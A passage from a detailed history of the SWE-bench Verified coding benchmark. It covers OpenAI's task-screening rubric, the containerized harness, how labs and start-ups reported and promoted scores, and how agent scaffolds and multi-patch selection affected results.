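4. They then read the gold patch and the tests, and judged whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution.
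5. They estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and reported any other serious fault.
6. For each question, OpenAI took the worst of the three labels. It discarded a task if the issue or the tests had a label of 2 or 3, or if anyone had reported another major fault.
7. From the tasks that remained, it kept as many as possible of those that would take more than an hour, and filled the remaining places at random to reach 500.

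| Severity | The issue | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear about what a solution requires | Accept all possible solutions |
| 1 | Has gaps, but a sensible reading exists | Accept most solutions, but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague about what would count as success | Reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Are too narrow or too broad, or check for something else |

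The instructions include the scikit-learn task as an example, with its issue rated 2 and its tests rated 3. Developers had to justify both ratings in at least 100 characters and refer to specific files or functions where relevant.

At least one developer flagged the issue description in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%, and many tasks were flagged for both. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160, and chose the final 500 from the roughly 540 that remained. It released them as *SWE-bench Verified* on 13 August 2024. OpenAI also published the developers' labels, so other researchers could use them to filter the tasks by a different rule.

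The question about tests mainly covered whether they would reject a good patch. Developers could also report tests that were too easy to pass, but mostly had to do so under "other issues". This focus suited a team worried about underestimating its models, but it gave less protection against wrong patches that pass the tests, which Zhang and Fan had already found in AutoCodeRover's results.

### What the any-of-three rule does

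One objection was enough to remove a task, even if the other two developers thought it was fine. A rule like this can remove most of a dataset even when each reviewer objects to only a minority of it, so the 68.3% is not a reliable measure of how much of SWE-bench was broken.

As an illustration, suppose that all three reviewers reject the same share of tasks, *p*, and do so independently. A task survives only if all three accept it, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)³. For 31.7% of tasks to survive and the other 68% to be removed, each reviewer has to reject about 32%. If removing a task took two objections instead of one, the same reviewers would remove only about 24%.

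Reviewers of the same task notice some of the same faults, so their judgments are not independent, and the typical developer probably objected to more than 32% of tasks. But they agreed less than one might expect. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard measure of agreement calculated from OpenAI's published labels. The measure is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.67. The scores were 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the clarity of the issues.

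OpenAI's contractors probably disagreed because people differ over how much an engineer should be expected to infer from a short bug report, not because the contractors were careless. In a study by Oliva and colleagues, seven software-engineering researchers spent seven weeks labelling 840 tasks from another dataset under the same rubric. They met at least weekly to discuss disagreements, but their weekly agreement scores were no better than the contractors', and the score for agreement about the tests once fell slightly below zero.

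OpenAI acknowledged that its rule was probably overzealous and said it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones. That is sensible when there are plenty of tasks to spare, but the screening was expensive. Oliva and colleagues estimated that the labelling took about 2,265 hours, which works out at 27 minutes for each of the 5,097 reviews, and that such work costs around $100,000 per thousand tasks.

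### The containerized harness

OpenAI's third complaint, after vague issues and unfair tests, was that a correct patch could fail because of how the computer running the tests was set up. For example, a slightly different version of one supporting package can make a test fail regardless of the patch.

The SWE-bench report *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (June 2024) explains why Jimenez, Yang and their colleagues rebuilt the harness. They had originally relied on conda, a common tool for installing a chosen set of packages, and expected it to give everyone the same results. In April they began specifying the exact version of each package, but scores still varied with the operating system and the user's settings. They then worked with six members of OpenAI's Preparedness team to rebuild the harness on Docker. Docker runs a program inside a *container*, an isolated environment with its own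 system files and software, so the program runs under the same conditions on any suitable machine.

The new harness built these environments in three layers. The first held the basic software that every task needed, the second consisted of about 60 environments with Python packages shared by groups of tasks, and the third added the code and remaining packages for each task. The harness then applied the patch and ran the tests inside that task's container. A user with a 16-core machine could check a full set of answers to SWE-bench Lite in about half an hour. Storing all the task environments reduced this to under 15 minutes, but for the whole benchmark they took up about 2,000 gigabytes. Agents could also work inside the same containers, so the tests they ran themselves behaved like the tests later used to score them.

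The harness's developers checked it by running it on the gold patches, which should always pass. In the new containers, 2,289 of the 2,294 passed, including all 300 in Lite. This check finds broken installations but not unfair tests. For example, the gold patch for the scikit-learn task passes because it contains the exact warning the test looks for. OpenAI therefore also needed people to read the tasks.

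### Why GPT-4o's score doubled

GPT-4o, using the Agentless scaffold, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified (166 of 500 tasks). The model and scaffold were the same, so the difference came from the choice of tasks.

Part of the explanation is that Verified has more easy tasks. *SWE-bench Multimodal* gives the developers' time estimates for each version of the benchmark. The figures for the original come from the 1,699 reviewed tasks, and those for Lite from the 231 Lite tasks among them.

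| Estimated time to fix | Original | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 56.3% | 52.2% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Only 9% of the tasks in Verified (45 of 500) were expected to take more than an hour, compared with 22% in the original, even though OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could. By these figures, about 377 of the reviewed tasks would take over an hour, and only about one in eight of them reached Verified, compared with more than one in three of the shorter tasks. Larger changes probably leave more room for the issue to omit details and for the tests to be too specific.

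The easier mix could have raised GPT-4o's score from 16% to about 25% at most, still eight points short of the actual result. This upper limit assumes that the only tasks GPT-4o solved on the original benchmark were in the shortest category, which grew from 24.5% of the benchmark to 38.8%. If GPT-4o's success rate was instead half as high in the second category as in the first, and a sixth as high for anything over an hour, the new mix would give it only about 19%.

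OpenAI made the same separation with actual results. It averaged the scores of several open-source scaffolds running GPT-4o and compared them within each category of difficulty, such as tasks that take under 15 minutes. The success rates within categories were higher on Verified than on the original, most clearly in the two shortest categories, which have the most tasks. If Verified merely contained more easy tasks, these rates would have stayed the same, as they appeared to when OpenAI compared the original with Lite. OpenAI took the increase as consistent with the removal of impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

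The comparison is good evidence that the easier mix of tasks was not the whole cause, but not every task the screening removed was impossible. Some vague issues are merely harder than clear ones, and removing those also raises the success rate within a category. The headline scores support this. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the surviving tasks and 16% of all of them, it must have solved roughly 8% of the ones OpenAI removed. The model therefore passed around 90 tasks that at least one developer considered unfit, whether because it guessed well, because it had memorized the original fix, or because the objection was mistaken.

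The choice of scaffold also mattered a great deal. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives GPT-4o's score on Verified as 23% with SWE-agent, ten points below its score with Agentless. The 19% in the system card was lower still, although OpenAI said it had used the best public scaffolds available at the time of that test. The gap between 19% and 33.2% is too wide for the easier mix of tasks alone to plausibly explain.

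### What the screening could not fix

OpenAI was fairly open about the new version's limits, including contamination. Screening could not reduce contamination because the developers judged whether a task was fair, and a model may have memorised the answer to a fair task. Brand and Denain found that half of the issues in Verified dated from 2020 or earlier, so their fixes had been online for years before GPT-4o existed.

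OpenAI also warned that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of what it meant by medium autonomy, and that other tests were needed alongside it. Fixing a bug in a repository that someone else has set up is weak evidence of whether a model can acquire money or servers. The screening narrowed the range a little further by raising Django's share from 37% of the original benchmark to nearly half of Verified, and by favouring problems with a clear description and one evident solution. Brand and Denain argue that this makes the benchmark a somewhat biased sample of programming, because engineers often have to work from vague requests and find out what the person wants.

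The time estimates assume an engineer who can find the solution, but OpenAI did not expect a typical engineer to solve every task. The estimates may also be too short. When the research group METR paid engineers to attempt six tasks from Verified for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the four estimated at less than 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the projects. The estimates do seem to rank the tasks sensibly, since the gold patches average 5 changed lines in the shortest category, 14 in the next and 50 for tasks of one to four hours.

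Some flawed tasks also passed the screening. In June 2025 Brand and Denain examined by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 to be invalid. They estimated that between 5% and 10% of Verified was flawed, which they considered relatively low. OpenAI's audit in 2026 was much less favourable and contributed to its decision to stop using the benchmark.

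### A safety test that was also a better contest

OpenAI declared that Verified superseded both the original test set and Lite. It had made the changes for safety testing, but they were equally useful to anyone competing for a high score. Entrants no longer lost points for failing to guess the wording of a warning, and the containers made it easier to compare results from different laboratories. A run also cost less than a quarter as much as on the full benchmark, or about $1,230 at SWE-agent's early 2024 cost per task. Costs soon fell further, and a Princeton leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists complete runs with models from later in 2024 at $67 to $367.

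OpenAI itself made the first commercial use of Verified, within a week of its release. On 20 August, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced that customers could pay to train their own versions of the model on examples they chose. To promote the service, it cited Genie, a programming agent that Cosine had built on such a version and that had solved 43.8% of Verified, a record at the time. For the Preparedness team, the same result was evidence that outsiders could get considerably more autonomy out of GPT-4o than the 19% in the system card suggested.

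## How the score became a headline for AI companies (late 2024 to 2025)

On 22 October 2024, two months after OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, its competitor Anthropic used the benchmark to launch an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported that the model solved 49.0% of the tasks, up from 33.4% for the previous version, and gave this result before any other benchmark. The previous record was 45%, and Anthropic claimed to outscore every publicly available model, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, as well as specialised coding agents.

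Unlike most earlier entrants, Anthropic had both trained the model and built a scaffold to suit it. In a companion post for engineers, Anthropic suggested that the benchmark had become popular partly because its tasks came from real projects and partly because no model had yet passed 50% on Verified, which left room to improve. The benchmark also tested a whole agent, and start-ups had shown how much a better scaffold could improve the same model's results. The open-source agent OpenHands passed 50% a week later, on 29 October, scoring 53.0% with Anthropic's new model, as Ganhotra recorded in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024).

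### From the leaderboard to the launch post

On launch day, the news site SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated the score's rise from 33.4% to 49% and described an arms race among AI companies to produce the best model for programmers.

During 2025, AI companies put the score nearer the top of their announcements. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, published in February, showed a bar chart of Verified results before those of any other benchmark. In May, Anthropic used a similar chart to introduce Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In September, it called Claude Sonnet 4.5 state of the art on Verified, which it said "measures real-world software coding abilities". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, published on 7 August, gave the model's score of 74.9% in its second sentence. OpenAI's main launch post listed the same figure under "real-world coding", next to scores for mathematics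 and health.

Press headlines sometimes described the benchmark without naming it. That autumn, TechRadar reported in a headline that GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, had a 74.5% success rate at "real world coding". The article named SWE-bench Verified, but someone who read only the headline would not know that the figure was measured on old issues from 12 Python projects.

### The reported scores

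The table gives scores that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for their own models. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) collected many of the Anthropic figures from Anthropic's announcements and safety reports. "Parallel attempts" means the system tried each task several times and chose one patch to submit, much as Agentless had done.

| Date | Model | Score | Tasks | Scaffold | Attempts and extra computation |
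|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 49.0% | 500 | Anthropic's: command line and file editor | One attempt |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 489 | Anthropic's, with a planning tool | One attempt |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.3% | 489 | Anthropic's, with a planning tool | Parallel attempts, ranked |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 69.1% | 477 | OpenAI's | Average of several runs; high reasoning effort |
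| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 500 | Anthropic's | One attempt, average of several runs |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 79.4% | 500 | Anthropic's | Parallel attempts |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 500 | Anthropic's | One attempt, average of several runs |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.2% | 500 | Anthropic's | Parallel attempts |
| Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 500 | Anthropic's | One attempt, average of several runs |
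| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 | OpenAI's, with an added prompt | Average of several runs; high reasoning effort |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 500 | Anthropic's | One attempt |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 500 | Anthropic's | Parallel attempts |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 500 | Anthropic's | One attempt, average of several runs |

Some of the entries about averages follow from arithmetic. Each of the 500 tasks is worth 0.2 points, so a single run cannot score 72.5% or 80.9%. No whole number of tasks out of 477 comes to 74.9%, so OpenAI must also have averaged several runs, although it does not mention this in its post. An average is a better estimate than one run, which may have been lucky. By February 2026 Anthropic was averaging 25 runs for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Keenable.

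Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in the same week, with scores of 74.5% and 74.9%. The scores are not directly comparable because Anthropic counted all 500 tasks, while OpenAI left out 23 whose solutions did not reliably pass on its computers. GPT-5 would have scored about 71% if it had failed all 23 and about 76% if it had solved them all. Claude's score lies between the two, so it is unclear from the published figures which model did better.

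OpenAI had a good reason to leave out these 23 tasks, since correct patches might have failed because of its own setup, and it published the full list. Still, the omissions changed the mix of tasks slightly, because seven came from matplotlib and only two from Django, which supplies nearly half of Verified. OpenAI had also given GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly. The same prompt did not help o3, and OpenAI did not say in the post whether it would have helped Claude.

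Other companies left out tasks too. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* described the practice as fairly common among AI developers, and the research group excluded 16 tasks from its own tests. Anthropic left out 11 when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but used all 500 for later releases. Counting those 11 as failures would lower the model's single-attempt score from 63.7% to 62.3%.

Parallel attempts made a much bigger difference, adding between five and seven and a half points for each of the four models in the table that have scores both with and without them. A reader who overlooked this could easily misjudge progress. Claude Sonnet 4's 80.2% in May, with parallel attempts, looks almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% in November, with a single attempt, but the single-attempt scores rose from 72.7% to 80.9%. Some reporters made the distinction clear. R&D World, for example, described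 Opus 4.1's result as the highest in a standard configuration and noted that Sonnet 4 had scored higher with parallel computation.

Even "one attempt" can involve very different amounts of work. In its October 2024 test, Anthropic let the model continue until it stopped on its own or filled its 200,000-token context window, and many successful runs took hundreds of steps. SWE-agent had stopped each run when its cost reached $4.

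A single model could therefore have several scores. A Princeton leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists a run of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 38.0%, 11 points below Anthropic's figure. OpenHands scored 53.0% with the same version. CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab that uses extra computation on each task, scored 57.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores span 19 points, more than the gap between Anthropic's single-attempt scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

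Epoch AI and Vals AI, a company that tests models, responded by running many models with the same simple scaffold, and the benchmark's creators added a similar track to their leaderboard. Its documentation, also titled *SWE-bench Verified*, states that the aim is not to keep tuning the setup for higher scores. These tests compare models more fairly, but they may understate what a model can do with a scaffold designed for it. Companies preferred to launch models with their own, higher figures.

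By November 2025 the leading models had similar scores. Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* listed 80.9% for Opus 4.5, 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It also quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who wondered what such small margins meant for real problems. When his early access to Opus 4.5 ended, he went back to Sonnet 4.5, which had scored almost four points lower, and "kept on working at the same pace". One person's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that a gap of a few points can be hard to notice in ordinary work.

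### Who submitted to the leaderboards

The public leaderboards continued to grow while the laboratories publicised scores in their own posts. Martinez and Franch, two software-engineering researchers in Barcelona, examined every entry on the Lite and Verified boards. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2026) covers entries up to 17 July 2025 and looks closely at how the systems worked. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) extends the count to 18 September.

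The leaderboards did not require entrants to explain who they were or how their systems worked, so Martinez and Franch researched each entry themselves. They read the linked website and the files submitted with the results, searched Google for the system's name, and checked LinkedIn pages, which they also used for company sizes. They then sorted the entries by type of submitter, related product, openness of the code and underlying model. They dropped a planned analysis by country because the information was too unclear.

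The September count found 79 entries on Lite and 133 on Verified, from 77 submitters in all.

| Submitter | Lite entries | Verified entries |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 32 (41%) | 74 (56%) |
| – of which large and publicly traded | 7 (9%) | 25 (19%) |
| – of which small (under 50 employees) | 19 (24%) | 33 (25%) |
| Universities | 25 (32%) | 42 (32%) |
| University–company partnerships and university spin-offs | 12 (15%) | 13 (10%) |
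| Open-source groups, individuals and unknown | 10 (13%) | 4 (3%) |

Companies submitted a minority of the entries on Lite but a majority on Verified. The share from large publicly traded companies, such as Amazon, was twice as high on Verified as on Lite. Individual developers had two entries on Lite and none on Verified.

In the July study, companies' share of Verified was even higher, at 66%. It fell over the next two months because universities added 22 entries while companies added nine. Princeton submitted 21 of those 22, all for mini-SWE-agent, the simple successor to SWE-agent, each with a different model. Without those 21, companies would still have had 66% of the entries in September. A share of entries is a rough measure of who was taking part, because one team can submit many times.

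Martinez and Franch divided the history of the two boards into five phases:

1. *October 2023 to May 2024.* All entries were on Lite.
2. *To mid-September 2024.* Both boards had entries, but Lite grew faster.
3. *To mid-November 2024.* Verified grew suddenly and caught up, at 41 entries each.
4. *To mid-February 2025.* The boards remained about the same size.
5. *From mid-February 2025.* Verified kept growing while Lite slowed. The last entry on Lite dates from 27 June 2025.

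The boundary between the first two phases is partly an artefact, because Verified did not exist until August 2024 but its leaderboard included some older results under their original dates. The third phase is more revealing, since it shows companies and researchers moving to Verified within about three months of its release, after OpenAI had declared that it superseded the other versions. Anthropic's launch fell in the middle of this phase, though most of the new entries may have been unrelated to it.

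How entrants described their systems also changed. In the July study, scientific papers described 39 of the 79 Lite entries and 40 of the 99 Verified entries, while blog posts described 18 and 38. Entrants can publish a blog post as soon as they have a score, without explaining the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. By September, entrants had not named the model used in 18 Verified entries. Martinez and Franch suggest that light disclosure requirements may have made it easier for companies to take part, but with less openness.

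In September 2025 the top entry on Verified, at 76.8%, came from EPAM, a publicly traded software-services company that had built its agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. One passage in the study gives EPAM's score as 75.2%, but that is ByteDance's score, and the results table and a later section both list EPAM at 76.8%.

The leaderboard and the launch posts eventually gave different impressions of which system was best. AI Tech Connect's *EPAM's AI/Run Agent Tops SWE-bench Verified at 76.8%* (2026) still had EPAM in first place in June 2026, with 76.8% to Anthropic's roughly 73.2%, although Anthropic had announced a score of 80.9% in November 2025.

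### What laboratories, start-ups and buyers wanted from the number

The AI labs were competing for a large market in programming tools. A survey of businesses by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that coding accounted for much of Anthropic's gain in its share of business spending. A company could claim the lead in that market by citing a single percentage from a public test.

Anthropic's sales page *The best AI for developers* displays "70.3%" in its opening section, near a button marked "Speak with sales". This was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score with parallel attempts. A customer who ran the model once on each problem could expect a result closer to 63.7%, its score without parallel attempts, and only on problems like those in the benchmark.

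Start-ups could use the leaderboard to appear equal to much larger companies. Vakhreev (2025), in *Refact.ai is now the #1 open-source AI Agent on SWE-bench*, announced that Refact.ai's agent had solved 352 of Verified's 500 tasks, or 70.4%. A few weeks later, the company's newsletter, which normally covered new features, contained no product news. Bystrakova (2025), in *May Updates*, led with the ranking and with what had interested chief technology officers at a trade event in Dublin. She added that Refact.ai had beaten agents running Claude Sonnet 4 while using the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company's website later carried a notice that its cloud service would soon shut down.

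Another start-up, Augment Code, promoted its product with the score of a system it did not sell. *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reported 65.4% on the company's first submission and invited readers to sign up for its programming assistant. But for the benchmark, Augment Code did not use its own models. It copied the structure of Anthropic's published scaffold and used OpenAI's o1 to help combine the candidate answers. The company disclosed this, but the score was still poor evidence about the assistant. Martinez and Franch warn more generally that the product linked to an entry is not necessarily what the entrant tested.

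They also found that entries linked to publicly available products had a median score of 55.8% on Verified, against 39.6% for non-commercial tools. This doesn't mean that selling a product makes an agent better, because academic entries include many of the oldest systems and Princeton's tests of weaker models, which lower the non-commercial median.

The evidence on whether SWE-bench scores influenced investors and acquirers is mostly circumstantial, as it was with Cognition's funding after Devin's launch. Sonar, an established software company, acquired the university spin-off behind AutoCodeRover in February 2025. The leaderboard had probably helped make AutoCodeRover known, though Sonar may have had other reasons for the acquisition.

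The most frequently cited evidence about how companies choose tools is weaker than it first appears. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) writes that Verified scores had come to appear regularly in sales presentations and executive briefings. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers as showing that companies routinely used outside benchmarks when choosing a model. The survey is *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (2025), by a16z, which invests in AI companies. According to AI Native Landscape's *The $-Per-Week CIO*, the survey covered 100 officers from 15 industries and included more than 25 interviews.

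The survey found that companies used outside benchmarks, in addition to their own tests, to narrow down their options. The example it named, however, was LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A summary by SaaStr, a publication for software businesses, likened such benchmarks to the "Magic Quadrant", a chart that companies consult when they choose software suppliers. The survey therefore supports the claim that buyers look at public scores, but it doesn't show how many looked at SWE-bench or chose a tool because of it.

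Some of the businesses that depended most on coding models ran their own tests. GitLab, which runs a platform for software teams, tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own kind of work before the October 2024 launch. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had set records on many of its early testers' private tests, and the makers of the code editor Windsurf said it was the best model in their own tests. These endorsements come from launch posts, so they are bound to be favourable. But they suggest that a company able to test models on its own code would use the public score mainly to decide which ones to try.

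### Reporting a score and aiming for it

Companies clearly wanted high scores and publicised them, but this doesn't by itself show that they designed or trained their systems to raise the score. A laboratory could build a better programming model for its customers, run Verified at the end and report the result. To show that Verified was an optimization target, we would need evidence of decisions that developers made in order to score higher on it.

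There is some direct evidence that developers tuned scaffolds and prompts for the benchmark. Refact.ai said its main goal was the highest possible score in a single attempt, and it revised its agent's prompt after an earlier run on Lite. OpenAI found that a prompt about checking solutions helped GPT-5 but not o3, and used it for GPT-5's reported result. That is a mild form of tuning, and checking solutions is sensible in any programming task. Anthropic also refined its tools by watching how models misused them. For example, it made the editor require a file's full path after models lost track of their current directory. But Anthropic said it had refined the tools on a wide variety of tasks, and this change would help with almost any of them.

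A company can also raise its published score by choosing which results to publish. Martinez and Franch warn that a team may test several models and submit only the best result, which hides how much the scores vary. They contrast this with Princeton's 21 entries. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, from another start-up, found that the same model in the same scaffold scored up to 1.2 points differently depending on which company hosted it, three times the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

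It is much harder to tell from the outside what a laboratory aimed for in training. In February 2025, Anthropic said it had optimised its reasoning models somewhat less for mathematics and programming contests and more for the tasks businesses use them for. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 on real-world coding tasks with help from start-ups and larger companies. Both companies were describing training for the kind of work that SWE-bench Verified tests. Such training would raise the score even if nobody at the company cared about the benchmark.

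Stronger evidence that developers targeted SWE-bench Verified would be an internal target for the score, or a record of developers using it to choose between versions of a model. Training tasks drawn from the same 12 projects, or built to resemble the benchmark closely, would also suggest this. Laboratories rarely publish such details, but outsiders can compare a model's progress on Verified with its progress on new tasks of similar difficulty. If a model improved much more on Verified, its developers might have trained it towards the benchmark, or it might have memorised public fixes that nobody had deliberately selected for training.

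## From elaborate scaffolds to trained models (2025)

The laboratories said little about how they trained their models, but many of the start-ups and university groups on the leaderboards explained how they had built their scaffolds. They described what they had added to raise their scores, and some said they had chosen a component because it did better on Verified. Martinez and Franch read the available descriptions of 80 systems submitted to the Lite and Verified leaderboards by July 2025 and compared them stage by stage.

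### What the scaffolds contained

Martinez and Franch divided the work into seven stages taken from an earlier survey of software-maintenance agents. Some systems skipped one or more stages.

1. *Preparation.* The scaffold summarises the codebase before the model starts. Several systems drew a graph of which files, classes and functions contain or use one another. Aider, an open-source programming tool, made a short map of the main classes and functions and sent it to the model with every request.
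2. *Reproducing the bug.* Entrants could not see the hidden tests, so many had the model write its own script that fails while the bug is present. SpecRover, the successor to AutoCodeRover, had one agent write this test and another judge whether it matched the issue.
3. *Locating the bug.* Methods ranged from keyword search to comparing which lines run in failing and passing tests. Alibaba's Lingma Agent simulated many routes through its graph of the code and scored them, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search. The start-up CodeStory tried the same technique and dropped it because runs took too long.
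4. *Splitting the task.* Anthropic's planning tool simply prompted the model to write down its thoughts as it worked. In CodeR, a "manager" agent read the issue and picked one of four ready-made plans.
5. *Writing the patch.* Many systems wrote several. PatchPilot used three differently worded prompts, one of which asked for the smallest possible change. Zencoder ran four agents side by side, each with its own model and set of tools.
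6. *Checking it.* Most systems ran the project's existing tests and, if they had one, the script that reproduced the bug. AppMap Navie ran every test in the repository, while Aegis ran only those whose file names resembled the names of the edited files. Some sent failed patches back to the model with the error messages.
7. *Ranking the candidates.* If more than one patch survived, the scaffold took a vote, asked another model to choose, or used a model trained to score patches.

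A capable programmer with a command line could do nearly all of this unaided. The code map reduces the searching the model has to do, and the compulsory reproduction script ensures that it tests its work, which it might not do otherwise. The value of each part therefore depended on what the model did badly, and a better model could make it useless or even harmful. For example, Refact.ai entered an agent in April 2025 that used OpenAI's o4-mini to criticise its own draft patch. Its developers later removed this step because the agent did better when it just ran the tests and used the results to decide what to do next.

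### No winning design

Martinez and Franch also classified the systems by who decided the order of work. In a *fixed* workflow, such as Agentless, a person scripts every step. In a *guided* workflow, a person lays out the stages and the model decides how to move within and between them. In a *free* workflow, such as SWE-agent, the model gets a goal and some tools and chooses every action. Any of these workflows can use several agents, each with its own role and instructions, and a fixed workflow can also use none.

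| Design | Entries on Verified | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, no agent | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Fixed workflow, one agent | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Fixed workflow, several agents | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| Guided workflow, one agent | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| Guided workflow, several agents | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% |
| Free, one agent | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |
| Free, several agents | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% |
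| Too little information | 16 | 43.9% | 66.4% |

The best scores of three very different designs are within two points of one another, and Martinez and Franch concluded that no single architecture prevailed. The systems without agents scored lower, and the difference from three of the other groups was statistically significant. But that group includes the one-reply baselines that the benchmark's creators ran with models as old as Claude 2, so its low median partly reflects older models. Every row has the same problem, since nobody ran all these designs with the same model.

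Developers disagreed about using several agents. Cognition, the maker of Devin, published an argument against it, saying that agents that cannot see one another's work make decisions that do not fit together. One day later, Anthropic published a favourable account of the multi-agent system it had built for research tasks. The two companies' views overlapped, though, because Anthropic also wrote that such systems are poorly suited to most coding tasks, where the agents would all need the same information.

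Some entrants reached a similar view through trial and error. The company nFactorial split its system into specialists for finding, fixing and editing, then merged the finder and the fixer because important details got lost between them. Warp, whose agent scored 71% on Verified, tried separate agents for testing, planning and reasoning but settled on a single main agent because it was the most reliable. More playfully, the developer Alex Sima built 13 teams of agents modelled on the organisation charts of large technology companies, including a tree of managers for Amazon and small competing teams for Apple. His entry solved 27.67% of Lite.

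### Several patches, one submission

Writing several patches and submitting the best one paid off in many different designs. The basic reason is simple probability. Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 4, this is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375. A system that solves half its tasks in one attempt would produce a correct patch for almost 94% of them in four attempts.

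Real systems gain far less from repeated attempts because their failures are correlated. A model that misunderstands an issue once will probably misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, a model solves the same half of the tasks every time, so it scores 50% no matter how many attempts it gets.

The system also has to recognise the correct patch without seeing the hidden tests. If it picks a correct patch 80% of the time when at least one is available, the 94% above falls to 75%. If it picks at random, four attempts give the same 50% success rate as one.

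*How Trae Achieves 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified* (Gao, 2025) describes how TRAE, a programming agent from TikTok's owner ByteDance, made five separate attempts at every task. Single runs solved between 60.6% and 62.8% of tasks. OpenAI's o1 then chose among the patches that had passed the project's existing tests, which raised the score to 68.2%. Six days later, *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified* (Gao and Tian, 2025) reported 70.6% using patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, none of which had exceeded 62.6% in a single run.

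In the 70.6% version, TRAE discarded patches that failed existing tests and grouped the rest by whether they produced the same program, ignoring comments. It provisionally chose a patch from the largest group, since several models had written the same code separately. A *selector agent*, which had access to the codebase and could run code, then examined that patch. If the agent was unsure, TRAE removed duplicates and had several selector agents vote on the remaining patches.

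A later paper, *Trae Agent* (2025), contains the figures needed to test the formula. ByteDance's researchers generated two sets of three patches for every task in Verified, one set with Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone and the other with a mixture of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1.

| Three patches per task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mixture of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Average for a single patch | 61.3% | 56.3% |
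| At least one correct, if attempts were independent | about 94% | about 92% |
| At least one correct, actual result | 70.0% | 73.4% |
| All three correct | 50.6% | 38.0% |
| Score with Augment Code's selector | 63.1% | 58.9% |
| Score with TRAE's selector | 66.4% | 65.7% |

For Claude, all three patches passed on 253 of the 500 tasks and none passed on 150, so the choice of patch mattered on only the other 97. A random choice would have solved about 54 of these, and TRAE's selector solved 79. Augment Code's method, which shows a model the issue and the candidates and asks it to pick one, solved about 63.

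Mixing models made the failures less alike, so 17 more tasks had at least one correct patch than with Claude alone. But the two weaker models also contributed more wrong patches, and with three patches per task the final score was slightly lower. Devlo, another start-up, reached 70.2% with a mixture of three models and argued that models with different training notice different things. The 17 additional tasks in *Trae Agent* support that argument.

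Extra candidates could even lower the score. When Gao and Tian used o1 as a simple selector, it scored highest with five or six patches and did worse with eight or nine than with three or four. *Trae Agent* suggests that a bigger pool contains more plausible wrong answers, and that the prompt becomes so long that relevant details get lost. TRAE's own selector kept improving up to ten patches, the most the researchers tried.

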